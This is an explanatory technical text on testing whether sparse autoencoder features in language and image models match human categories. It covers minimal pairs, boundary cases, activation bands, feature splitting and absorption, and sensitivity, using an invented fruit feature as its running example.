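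Ma and colleagues tested this in 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer, a set of reasoning texts and a way of ranking features. They took 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary ones, cut them to 64 tokens, and usually selected the 100 features with the largest difference. For each feature they found the words and short phrases that activated it most. They then put a few of these, typically three tokens, into ordinary text, using eight methods such as placing them at the start or scattering them. They measured the effect with Cohen's d:

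d = (average activation with insertions − average activation without) ÷ standard deviation

The share of features with a d of at least 0.2 under the most effective method ranged from 45% to 90% across the 14 main configurations, and from 43% to 96% across the remaining eight, which used other models or rankings.

A d of 0.2 is a small effect, however. If the activations followed a bell curve, a text with insertions would activate the feature more strongly than a text without them only about 56% of the time. Ma and colleagues call a feature "token-driven" only if its d reaches 0.8, where the figure would be about 71%. Between 23% and 66% of the features reached this level in the main configurations. In the two Gemma 2 models, no more than 8% did.

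Activation sizes show a similar pattern. In one configuration, inserting three tokens raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning. But a few very active features dominate that mean, and the median rose only from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on real reasoning. The inserted tokens therefore explain only part of the response of many of these features.

Features unaffected by the inserted words could still respond to something other than reasoning, such as a sentence structure. Ma and colleagues gave up to 20 of these features per configuration to Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google. Based on the texts that activated a feature, Gemini proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting. It then wrote ordinary text containing the pattern, and paraphrases of the reasoning texts that left out the pattern but were meant to keep the reasoning. Ordinary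 text counted as a false alarm if it pushed the feature above half of its highest activation on reasoning. A paraphrase counted as a miss if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that highest value. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind per round, and stopped early if it had three false alarms and three misses.

None of the 248 features analysed from the main configurations was classified as a genuine reasoning feature. One responded to "I" and "first" together with adverbs such as "effectively" and "thoroughly". It fired strongly on a description of stocking a break room with coffee, but not on a plain account of how many stickers Jane has left after giving some away.

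The result of zero out of 248 is weaker evidence than it seems. Fifty attempts to find a false alarm would probably succeed against most features, including a fairly good one. The invented fruit feature might well fail too, since it fires on Apple's revenue and misses lychees. Three counterexamples show that a feature isn't perfect but don't show how often it errs. Some of the paraphrases also seem to remove the reasoning along with its style. One replaces a passage about working out an answer with a list of ways machine learning helps healthcare. A person applying a written rule might decide that the list isn't in the category, in which case the feature was right not to fire.

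Ma and colleagues conclude that a large difference between two kinds of text supports only a hypothesis about what a feature means, and their experiments support this well. They leave open the possibility that SAEs contain information about reasoning. It could be spread over many features, or a single feature could respond to both a cue and the reasoning behind it. They also amplified the top three features in one model, which lowered its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. That doesn't settle what the features represent, since a strong enough push in any direction could disrupt a model.

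### Pairs of images

For images, Klotz and colleagues built pairs by using an image model to change one thing in a photograph. In their synCUB dataset, one attribute of a bird changes, such as a plain breast becoming spotted, while the pose and background stay the same. It has 2,933 pairs covering 43 attributes. In synCOCO, the model removes one kind of object, such as an umbrella or a car, from an everyday scene. All 2,534 pairs are removals because adding an object often produces an implausible picture.

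They first match each attribute to one or more features using ordinary labelled photographs. (For several features at once they use a greedy algorithm, and the group fires if any member does.) They then run the pairs through the model. For each pair, the response is 1 if the matched features start firing after the edit, −1 if they stop, and 0 if nothing changes. The score averages these responses separately for attributes that the edit added and attributes that it removed:

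TAPAScore = average response to additions − average response to removals

TAPAScore stands for "targeted attribute perturbation alignment score". Perfect features would score 2 on synCUB, where every edit replaces one attribute with another, and 1 on synCOCO, where the first term is zero. Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero.

If we treat each of the 100 fruit pairs as an edit that turns a non-member into a member, the average response is 0.62. The average would be the same whether the other 38 pairs were all false alarms or all misses, so an editor should keep the four separate counts.

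Scores based on labelled photographs and scores based on edits often agreed, but not always. Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the outputs of CLIP, a model that links images and text. For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, the F1 match improved as the dictionary grew, peaking at 2,048 features, even after they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE. The TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller dictionary size and then fell sharply.

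On everyday scenes, the match improved with the number of features for all four types of SAE and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024. Beyond that, the TAPAScore fell for TopK and BatchTopK, a close variant, and fell slightly for JumpReLU at the largest size. For Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, the TAPAScore rose until 2,048 features but was lower overall. Across all the SAEs, a better match went with a higher TAPAScore on synCUB. On synCOCO, the match and the TAPAScore were almost unrelated for groups of features and negatively related for single features.

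One likely explanation is that a larger dictionary has more features for things that accompany an object. A feature for wet streets could match "umbrella" well in ordinary photographs and keep firing after the umbrella disappears. If language models behave the same way, someone who searches a larger dictionary for the highest F1 may choose a feature that is worse to edit. But these were small dictionaries for image models, so the sizes at which the scores diverge probably won't carry over.

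### What can go wrong with a pair

Changing only one thing is difficult. In synCOCO, a classifier first checked whether the object had gone. People then rejected 36.1% of the 2,504 pairs that passed, mostly because part of the object was still there. For synCUB, people reviewed only the pairs that the classifier flagged, and a later check suggests that about 10% of the unflagged pairs are faulty. Even a perfect feature would appear to fail on a pair in which nothing relevant changed. An editor who has a language model write fruit pairs should expect similar problems and have people check every pair.

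An unintended second change can also make a poor feature look good. "For lunch" and "for her pension" change the topic as well as the meaning of "apple", so a feature for lunch passes the test. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, avoided this by using a program to draw simple shapes. It drew each of 1,000 sets of positions and sizes with every combination of shape, edge and layout, so that nothing else differed within a pair. They also made a version in which color accompanied the category in 90%, 99% or 100% of the images, as a deliberate false cue.

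Text allows less control, but a template can keep most of the sentence the same. The editor could fill the blank in "She bought a crate of ___" with different fruit and vegetables, though this would test the feature on only one kind of sentence.

Some edits produce text that a model would rarely receive in use. Few real sentences begin with "Ripe, peel, orchard", so a feature that fires on such a sentence may never fire by mistake in practice. The editor can also test natural sentences that contain some of the same words, such as "The train to Orchard Park was late because the paint had started to peel." If the feature doesn't fire on these, the result from the insertions matters less. Edited photographs have the same weakness, since the SAEs were trained on real ones.

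Minimal pairs test only the distinctions their writer thinks of. Someone who doesn't think of lychees will write no pairs about them, so any failure of the feature on lychees will stay hidden. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that even experts can't find every gap by intuition. They conclude that a contrast set can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong but can't confirm that it is right. They recommend starting from examples drawn at random from the test set and listing the important distinctions in advance. For fruit, the numbered clauses of the category's rule already provide such a list, and several people could write pairs for each clause.

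They also advise against looking at a model's outputs while writing examples, because the examples then drift towards that model's particular mistakes. Trying a few examples first to see which distinctions are worth testing is acceptable. Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, wrote counterexamples to each reasoning feature after seeing what activated it. This finds failures efficiently, but the share of such examples on which a feature fails depends on how hard the writer searched. An editor can use both methods if the score comes only from pairs written without seeing the feature, and the targeted examples are used only to find new kinds of error.

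## Checking boundary cases and weak activations

Minimal pairs work best when it's clear whether each sentence fits the category. For example, a bag of dates contains fruit, but a list of dates doesn't. A sentence about a tomato has no clear label, because people disagree about whether tomatoes are fruit. A feature's response can also be unclear. An activation of 0.1 counts as firing at a threshold of zero, but ablating it changes the model's state far less than ablating an activation of 6. Nothing in an SAE's training ensures that a fruit feature will be strongly active on oranges, weakly active on tomatoes and inactive on trains, as an editor might want.

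### Typical members and disputed ones

People can reliably rate how well an item fits their idea of a category, a property psychologists call typicality. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, list 20 fruits in order of these ratings, with orange, apple and banana first and date, coconut, tomato and olive last. They also had 400 students list attributes of these fruits and of items from five other categories. Hardly any attribute applied to all 20 members of a category. One that applied to every fruit was "you eat it", which also applies to other foods, such as bread. The most typical members shared the most attributes with other members.

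An item can be atypical and still clearly belong to a category, as a coconut belongs to fruit. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students in two separate sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, to find out where membership is in doubt. The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, about typical members and about clear non-members, such as a cucumber as furniture. They disagreed about items in between, such as bookends as furniture, and often changed their answers between sessions. *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, reports changes of up to 22% for borderline questions such as whether an olive is a fruit.

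Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, compared typicality with membership for 482 of these items. The share of people who accepted an item rose with its typicality, with a correlation of 0.89, but 36 items were clear exceptions. More people accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit than the typicality ratings predicted, and fewer accepted orange juice. According to Hampton, a tomato fits a technical definition without resembling other fruit, while orange juice is closely associated with fruit without being one. Unfamiliar items also tend to get low typicality ratings, even from people who know that the items belong to the category.

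An editor should ask people whether a sentence belongs to the category, rather than how typical it is, and should tell them what the edit is for. In an experiment that Medin and Shoben describe, American students rated typicality from assigned points of view, such as a business person's or a hippie's. Students assigned the same point of view agreed with each other, but there was little agreement between points of view.

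### What a weak activation can mean

Researchers don't fully understand what the size of an activation represents. For this reason, *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which uses SAE features for statistical analysis of text, ignores activation size by default.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* lists several possible reasons why weak activations fit a feature's label less well than strong ones. The size of the activation may represent the model's confidence that the subject is present. The feature may respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ones, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature seems to do with other San Francisco landmarks. The SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, overlapping directions may interfere, or the label may be slightly wrong. A fruit feature's weak activations would fall on atypical fruits such as olives if activation followed typicality,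 but they could fall on text unrelated to fruit if they came from interference.

The closest direct evidence gives little reason to expect a link with typicality. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put category names and members into the sentence "This is a ___" and recorded which SAE features were active on the inserted word. They measured the similarity of two words as the number of features active on both divided by the number active on either. If the features followed typicality, "robin" should share more of them with "bird" than "penguin" does. But for most categories, the correlation with human typicality rankings was close to zero. This measure ignores activation strength and pools all active features, and the main results come from a very small model, Gemma 3 270M. A single well-chosen feature might follow typicality more closely, but an editor would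 have to test that feature directly.

### Collecting boundary cases

The best places to look for boundary cases are the disputed clauses of the category's rule and the sentences on which annotators disagreed during the pilot. Neither will cover everything, so it helps to work through a list of the ways in which a sentence can come close to a category. The verdicts below follow the invented fruit rule and its clauses:

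| Kind of case | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed member | "Add the olives." | Disputed |
| Unfamiliar member | "He bought a durian at the market." | In |
| Product | "She poured a glass of orange juice." | In |
| Other sense of the word | "The dates of the hearing have changed." | Out |
| Shared letters | "The plumber came at noon." | Out |
| Figure of speech | "Start with the low-hanging fruit." | Out |
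| Mention of the word only | "'Mango' has five letters." | Out |
| Negation | "There is no fruit in this cake." | In |
| Fiction | "The dragon ate nothing but pears." | In |
| Another language | "Sie aß eine Birne." ("She ate a pear.") | In, if the edit should work in German |
| Misspelling | "I had a bananna for lunch." | In |

Working through the list can also expose a mistake in the rule. For the allergy edit, the recipe assistant must still be able to tell people that a cake contains no fruit, so the rule needs to exclude negated sentences from the category.

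In their study of Llama 3.1, which includes the feature that fires on both "coffee" and "coffin", Ronge and colleagues found several of these kinds of failure. A feature labelled as the word "Morocco" and related concepts also fires on "morsel" and "morals", apparently because of the letters "mor". Another, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", fires just as readily on a photographer's exposure settings. When they steered the model against this feature, it stopped using the word "exposure" in a sentence about cameras and wrote instead that a setting changed the "way a picture looks".

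The same study shows why each word should be tested in more than one context. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" does not fire on the word "coffee" alone. It fires after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison" and "We drank poison". A more reliable feature, "mentions of coffee and related terms", fires on "coffee" even after a string of nonsense words, and also works on German and Japanese translations of a paragraph about a café. When Bolik and colleagues added adjectives such as "yellow" before a noun such as "shovel", some of the features that had been active on the noun stopped firing. A fruit feature that fires on "a mango" should therefore also be tested on "a small, bruised mango".

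Labels don't help much in choosing between similar features. Ronge and colleagues found five features about coffee in a single layer and wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label. Only two of the five lists produced the highest total activation in the feature they were written for. The researchers picked their examples by hand and don't claim they are representative, so an editor can't infer from the study how common such failures are. But a few dozen well-chosen phrases can be enough to find them.

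### Comparing activations with human judgments

Once the boundary cases are ready, the editor can ask about 20 people whether each sentence is about fruit, giving them the purpose of the edit but not the detailed rule. Descriptive annotation of this kind was unsuitable for the main test set, but here the disagreement is the thing to measure. Suppose that the sentence is "She bought some ___ at the market", and that these are the results (again invented):

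| Word | Raters who accept it, out of 20 | Feature's highest activation |
|---|---|---|
| mangoes | 20 | 6.0 |
| lychees | 19 | 0 |
| tomatoes | 11 | 1.5 |
| olives | 6 | 0 |
| onions | 0 | 0.8 |

If the editor plots activation against the share of raters who accept each sentence, the points for a well-matched feature should rise from left to right. Hampton looked for explanations of the items furthest from the curve, and the editor can do the same for lychees and onions, the furthest items here. Nearly all raters accept lychees and none accept onions, so disagreement among raters can't explain either error. Tomatoes and olives provide little evidence about the feature, because a person might have given either answer. Their order is also uncertain, since the 95% Wilson interval for 11 acceptances out of 20 runs from 0.34 to 0.74.

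The feature's response will vary between sentences, and the editor should compare that variation with the raters' disagreement. If the feature fires on tomatoes in five of ten sentences, and the raters are split on all ten, it is about as inconsistent as people are. But when all the raters accept mangoes as examples of the category in ten sentences and the feature fires in only five, the inconsistency comes only from the feature.

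To summarize the match across the whole set in one number, the editor can correlate whether the feature fires on each sentence (1 or 0) with the share of raters who accept it. For comparison, the editor correlates each rater's answers with the share of the other 19 who accept each sentence. If the average rater scores 0.70 and the feature scores 0.65, the feature follows the group nearly as well as one person does. If the feature scores 0.30, disagreement among raters about the category can't explain the poor match.

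In a small test of this type, Ronge and colleagues wrote sentences at four levels of relatedness to coffee, from quantum physics to a cappuccino in a coffeehouse. The activation of their well-behaved coffee feature rose at each level. However, the researchers assigned the levels themselves, so the test doesn't show how the feature's activation compares with the judgments of independent raters.

These ratings don't replace the written rule when the editor calculates precision and recall. Orange juice, for example, could harm someone with an allergy even though many people would say it isn't a fruit.

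### Precision by activation band

A program can recognise Arabic script, and checking the 2023 Arabic-script feature this way showed that it was far more precise at strong activations than at weak ones. For subjects that a program can't recognise, *Scaling Monosemanticity* used a language model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features on a scale from 0 (the feature's subject was irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the feature cleanly identified the text). The strongest activations all fitted the labels well, and weaker activations fitted them less well. The researchers had chosen features that were easy to interpret, so a typical feature may do worse.

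For the invented fruit feature, the earlier test results are enough to calculate precision in three bands. The table shows what would happen in 100,000 passages if 1% were about fruit:

| Highest activation in the passage | Fruit passages | Other passages | Share of all firings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 300 | 0 | 11% | 1.00 |
| Above 2, up to 5 | 300 | 198 | 18% | 0.60 |
| Above 0, up to 2 | 200 | 1,782 | 71% | 0.10 |

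The overall precision is 0.29, as before, but most of the false alarms are weak. An editor who looked only at the top band would think the feature matched the category perfectly, although that band contains about one in nine of the feature's activations.

Even the top band's perfect precision is uncertain, because it depends on finding no strong false alarms in 1,000 passages that weren't about fruit. The Wilson interval for that result extends up to 0.38%, or about 380 of the 99,000 other passages, and that many false alarms would reduce the band's precision to 0.44. Sampling directly from each band is much more informative. If the editor labelled 100 random firings from the top band and all were about fruit, the lower end of the interval for precision would be 0.96.

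How much the weak false alarms matter depends on the edit. *Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that they matter less because the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behavior. In a discussion of *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader agrees that removing small activations does less to the model's predictions but points out that it still does something. The reader suggests weighting each firing by its strength:

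weighted precision = total activation on members ÷ total activation on all inputs

If the average activations in the three bands were 7, 3 and 1, the fruit feature's weighted precision would be 3,200/5,576, or 0.57. This better reflects the total change from an ablation, which subtracts an amount proportional to the activation. The unweighted figure of 0.29 is the share of changed passages that are about fruit. Setting every firing to the same high value would make weak false alarms as harmful as strong ones.

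The editor could also leave weak activations alone. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that setting activations below a threshold to zero can make features more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. For the fruit feature, a threshold of 2 would avoid most of the false alarms but leave another 200 fruit passages unedited.

A newer measure, from He and colleagues, compares strong and weak responses without dividing a feature's firings into bands. A language model reads the label and writes some texts that should activate the feature strongly and others that should activate it weakly. The score is the difference between the average highest activations in the two groups:

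ΔA = A_high − A_low

A large difference suggests that the label describes something specific, but it doesn't show that the feature is inactive on the second group. If the averages are 100 and 5, the difference is 95, and ablating the feature might still change every text in the second group. An editor who uses this measure should report A_low separately, and could calculate it from the boundary cases that the rule puts outside the category.

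Activation strength may also help in choosing between features. *From What to How* (2025), a study of the image model CLIP, found that SAE features with higher peak activations tended to have more coherent sets of top images. How often a feature fired predicted coherence less well. But coherent top images are evidence only about a feature's strongest activations.

### Features that fire almost everywhere

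Ronge and colleagues list six features that are active on more than 90% of all tokens. One of them, labelled as references to climate change and its impacts, is active on 96.67%. If 1% of tokens were in text about climate change, this feature's precision at a threshold of zero couldn't exceed about 1%. Its strongest activations might still occur mostly in text about climate change, and sampling by activation band would show whether they do. Even so, ordinary ablation would change the model's state on almost every token.

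Other features respond strongly to a marker that the model receives at the start of every text. A feature labelled "monetary values and financial information" reaches its highest listed activation, 156, on this marker. Max pooling would therefore give every passage a score of at least 156, whether or not it mentioned money. Even the otherwise reliable coffee feature is about as active on the marker as on words about coffee, so a threshold of zero would count it as active on every passage.

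The editor can avoid this by leaving the marker out when calculating activations, but the edit should then leave it out too, or it would change every text in a way the test misses. Features that respond strongly to the marker can still be useful. Ronge and colleagues could often use them to steer the model in line with the features' labels, although the results were somewhat more erratic.

### Leaving out ambiguous examples

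Researchers often remove boundary cases before calculating a score. Huang and colleagues excluded sentences that were ambiguous or that the language model had generated incorrectly. This probably made little difference to their results, because they found more than 95% of the sentences to be valid.

Puri and colleagues discard passages that only partly express a concept. GPT-4o found 24,766 of these, compared with 19,716 that clearly expressed the concept, so the calculation would leave out more than half of the passages with any trace of a concept. Some may be partial only because the feature's label was vague, but many are probably passages where an edit could go wrong.

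Removing such examples makes a feature look better because the easy ones remain. Suppose that the fruit feature fires on 90 of 100 clear members, 2 of 100 clear non-members and 30 of 60 disputed sentences. The scores depend on what the editor does with the disputed sentences:

| Treatment of the 60 disputed sentences | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Count all as members | 0.98 | 0.75 |
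| Count all as non-members | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Count each by the share of raters who accept it | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The last row assumes that 60% of raters accept the disputed sentences on which the feature fires, and 40% accept the others. A sentence that 60% of raters accept counts as 0.6 of a member, so precision is (90 + 30 × 0.6)/122. Leaving out the disputed sentences gives the best result on both measures.

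Leaving out boundary cases can still be reasonable. Puri and colleagues treat a concept as either present or absent, which they call a necessary simplification, and they mainly aim to compare labels and labelling methods. If every method is tested on the same clear examples, the comparison can be fair even if all the scores are too high. Someone editing a model can also drop sentences that are too short or garbled to judge, or kinds of sentence that the edited model will never process.

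As with the labels, the editor has to decide which sentences to leave out before anyone sees the feature's activations. The editor should also report how many sentences were left out and how often the feature fired on them. The allergy edit would change half of the disputed sentences, and someone allergic to tomatoes would need to know which ones.

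## Finding the category members a feature misses

Reading the passages on which a feature fires can reveal false alarms but not misses, because a sentence about lychees that doesn't activate the fruit feature won't be among them. The invented feature fired on 800 of 1,000 labelled fruit passages, a recall of 0.80. The editor knows about the 200 misses only because annotators found those passages without using the feature.

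Low recall has several possible causes that need different fixes. Other features may cover the missing members, the label may be broader than the feature, the feature may be unreliable, or the model may barely represent those members at that layer.

### Feature splitting

Feature splitting spreads one category over several narrower features. A small dictionary might have one feature for mathematics, while a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports a simple case in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One feature fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L", so neither has high recall for the category "starts with L".

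A classifier limited to k features can detect splits when k is raised one step at a time. If the extra feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, it counts as part of a split. For the letter L, F1 jumped when the classifier could use a second feature, while for N it hardly changed.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, explains why larger dictionaries keep splitting features. Suppose two features with perpendicular directions of length one each have an activation of 1 on some passage, for a total of 2. A third feature pointing along the sum of the two directions would reconstruct the passage equally well with an activation of √2 (about 1.41), so its penalty would be smaller. If the dictionary has room, training can therefore lower the penalty by giving each common combination its own feature. This means that separate features for bananas and oranges are not evidence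 that the model lacks a general concept of fruit.

### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a general feature fires on most members of a category but misses certain ones because a more specific feature fires on them instead. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a feature for female names that misses "Lily" because another feature detects that name. Absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the passages that activate the general feature look like a fair sample of the category.

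Chanin and colleagues named the problem and showed why the sparsity penalty causes it. To put their argument in terms of fruit, suppose that the model represents fruit by a direction u and lychees by a perpendicular direction v, both of length one. Every lychee is a fruit, so the model's state is u + v on a lychee and u on any other fruit. Two features can reconstruct both states perfectly in two ways:

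| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the fruit feature | u | u |
| Direction of the lychee feature | v | u + v |
| Activations on another fruit | fruit 1, lychee 0 | fruit 1, lychee 0 |
| Activations on a lychee | fruit 1, lychee 1 | fruit 0, lychee 1 |
| Total activation on a lychee | 2 | 1 |

In the second version, the lychee feature also supplies the fruit direction, so the fruit feature is not needed on lychees. The encoder turns it off there by giving it the weights u − v. The fruit feature's activation is then (u − v) · (u + v) = 1 − 1 = 0 on a lychee and (u − v) · u = 1 on any other fruit.

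Training can move gradually from the first version to the second. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), give the fruit feature the weights u − δv, and give the lychee feature the direction v + δu. The reconstruction is perfect at every value of δ. On a lychee, the fruit feature's activation is 1 − δ and the lychee feature's is 1. If lychees make up a share p of all tokens and other fruit a share q, the average total activation is

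p(2 − δ) + q

This falls steadily as δ rises, so the penalty favors full absorption no matter how rare lychees are. The formula counts only activations. The penalty in *Scaling Monosemanticity* also multiplies each activation by the length of the feature's direction, so full absorption still lowers the penalty on a lychee, but from 2 to √2 rather than to 1.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training an SAE on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the SAE's feature for the general one stopped firing where both were present. When the general feature's strength varied, the SAE's feature for it sometimes still fired in those cases, but at about 0.2 instead of 1. A threshold above zero could turn such weak activations into misses.

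In Gemma 2 2B, one feature identifies tokens that start with "S" with an F1 of 0.81 but doesn't fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fires there instead. Its direction points only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it is active enough to contribute about as much of that direction as the general feature normally does. Ablating the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's preference for "S" as the word's first letter, but had no significant effect when the "starts with S" part was first removed from the feature's direction. Ablating only the general feature would therefore have left the model's knowledge of this word's first letter in place.

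"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. First-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features per token, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many.

Dorrell's analysis treats splitting and absorption as two solutions to the same problem. In an idealised dictionary that minimises the training objective, no feature fires only on inputs where another also fires, unless the two have the same direction. The dictionary therefore can't contain both a "labrador" feature and a "dog" feature that fires on every dog. Splitting removes the overlap by replacing "dog" with separate breed features, while absorption removes it by narrowing "dog" to "any dog without a feature of its own".

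Dorrell found no violations of this rule among about 14 million pairs of features in an SAE for GPT-2 small, using the kind of web text the SAE was trained on. Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, because features that rarely occur together in English web text may do so there. A feature's gaps can therefore change with the text, so an editor should measure recall on the kind of text the edited model will process.

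A general feature can also replace the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out when this is cheaper, using fruit as their example. Each kind of fruit has a direction v + αrᵢ, where v is common to all fruit, rᵢ is particular to one kind, and α sets the size of the particular part. Suppose that a text involves k kinds at once and that each active feature costs a fixed penalty λ. Separate features reconstruct the text perfectly at a cost of λk. One general feature costs λ but loses the particular parts, which adds an error of α²k. The general feature is cheaper when

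λ > α²k ÷ (k − 1)

If α² is 0.5, the general feature gives a lower loss only when the penalty exceeds 1 for text about two kinds of fruit, or 0.75 for text about three. It never gives a lower loss for text about a single kind. SAEs trained on artificial data switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. The tests on a real model compared dictionary directions, not which features fire, so they provide little evidence about how many members a feature would miss.

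### Absorbing features that overlap the category

The lychee example assumes that the specific feature lies entirely inside the general one. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that this is almost never true of real SAEs. They examined 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on the first-letter task and found 7,067 features that had absorbed part of a letter. None of these features lay inside the general feature for its letter, even when only 70% of its tokens had to be there. About half of these features' tokens didn't start with the letter.

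In one SAE, the feature for tokens that begin with "s" missed 682 of them, and a single other feature had absorbed 306 of those. That other feature detects the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including in "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it fires on begin with "s". The "s" feature doesn't match its label exactly either, since it also fires on some tokens with an "s" near the start. Tokens such as "stasis" fit both features, and the SAE uses the "st" feature for them.

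This means the features covering the missing fruit passages probably also respond to things other than fruit. There may also be many of these features. In one wide, sparse SAE, each letter had about 79 absorbing features on average, and 26 of them accounted for half of the absorbed tokens.

In the study, other features had absorbed only 19% of the tokens missed by the features matched to each letter. Some of the other misses occurred because the SAE had no feature for the letter, or because the model itself represented the first letter weakly, as with many Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber". A classifier trained on the model's full activations could still recognise the first letter of 84 such verbs that the "b" feature missed, but another feature had absorbed only one of them. The study tested only the spelling of single tokens, so the proportions may be quite different for a category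 like fruit.

The study also measures absorption using only labels and activations. A missed member counts as absorbed if another feature fires on it and at least half of that feature's firings are on members of the category. Across TopK SAEs, this measure correlated at 0.975 with one based on a trained classifier. The editor can apply it to the 200 missed fruit passages by listing every feature that fires on them and checking which fire mostly on fruit.

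### Testing a feature on text like its own examples

A feature can also fail to fire on text that closely resembles its own activating passages. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for this without a label. They collect 15 short passages that activate the feature, including the ten that activate it most, and have GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar passages. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

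They applied the test to an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features. Of 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. With only ten passages, a feature that fires on 80% of such text would fire on five or fewer about 3% of the time, so chance might explain some of the 82 but is very unlikely to explain the 23.

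Some generated passages may fail to activate a feature because GPT-4.1-mini imitated its examples poorly. To check this, people rated passages without knowing their source. They judged 79% of 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their feature to be indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated, while they rated every passage written for another feature as weakly related or unrelated. Most of these failures therefore seem to come from the features and not from the writing.

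Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Sensitivity also fell as size increased in smaller dictionaries of seven different designs. Tian and colleagues could test only features that fired often enough and still responded to shortened passages. This excluded 51% of features in the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% in the million-feature ones. The results may differ for rare features and for those that depend on a long context.

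*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested TopK SAEs for GPT-2 with paraphrases and reached a different conclusion about dictionary size. The study separately varied the number of features in the dictionary and k, the number that may be active on each token. For features active on between 0.5% and 5% of tokens, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128, but barely changed when the dictionary quadrupled in size. Sensitivity was much more stable for common features.

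Tian and colleagues, by contrast, found that sensitivity was higher in SAEs with more active features and fell with SAE size even when the number of active features was about the same. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the paraphrase test includes weak activations, while Tian and colleagues mostly start from strong ones. A larger k lets in more features that are barely above the cutoff, and a small change in wording can push these below it. In the paraphrase test, the activations closest to the cutoff disappeared 94% of the time and those farthest from it less than 1% of the time. The GPT-2 dictionaries were also much smaller, with at most about 12,000 features, so they don't rule out an effect of size in larger ones.

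### A wrong label or an unreliable feature

Sensitivity is not the same as recall. If none of the activating passages mentions lychees, the generated ones probably won't either, and a feature that misses every lychee can have perfect sensitivity. Comparing the two numbers helps to explain low recall:

| Recall on the category | Sensitivity | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The feature reliably detects something narrower than the category, or something else, so the label is wrong |
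| Low | Low | The feature is unreliable even on the kind of text that activates it |

Suppose a language model writes 100 sentences based on passages that activate the fruit feature, the feature fires on 94 of them, and raters find the sentences convincing. (All figures for fruit here and below are invented.) The feature is then fairly reliable, and its recall of 0.80 means that "fruit" is too broad a label.

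Sorting the 200 missed passages by subject should show what to leave out of the label. Suppose 70 are about banana plantations and the banana trade, 60 about citrus fruit, and 70 about lychees, dried figs and less common fruit. A narrower label would describe the feature better, but an editor who wants to change how the model handles all fruit would still need to cover the fruit it misses. Misses spread evenly over all kinds of fruit and sentences would instead suggest that the feature is unreliable.

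The editor can also train a classifier on the model's full activations and test it on the missed passages. If it recognises them, the model has the information at that layer and other features may carry it. If it doesn't, the editor should try another layer before searching the same dictionary for more features. In the most common kind of match Zhang and colleagues found, such a classifier typically recognised the first letter of 97% of the tokens the feature caught, but only 36% of those the feature missed.

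### Several features as one detector

If other features cover the missing members, the editor can treat a group of features as one detector that fires whenever any of them fires. Testing every possible group isn't practical, since a dictionary of 65,000 features contains about 2 billion pairs alone. Klotz and colleagues use a greedy method called Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, which adds one feature at a time:

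1. Start with an empty group and a list of all labelled members of the category.
2. Score every feature against the members still on the list, and pick the one with the highest F-beta score.
3. Calculate F1 for the group with this feature included, using the original labels. If F1 doesn't rise, leave the feature out and stop.
4. Otherwise add the feature, remove the members on which it fires from the list, and return to step 2, unless the group has reached its maximum size.

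Once a member is removed from the list, step 2 counts any further firing on it as a false alarm. A second general fruit feature that fires on the same 800 passages would therefore score badly, while a banana feature that fires on 70 missed ones could score well. Taking the three features with the highest individual F1 scores might instead select three versions of the same feature.

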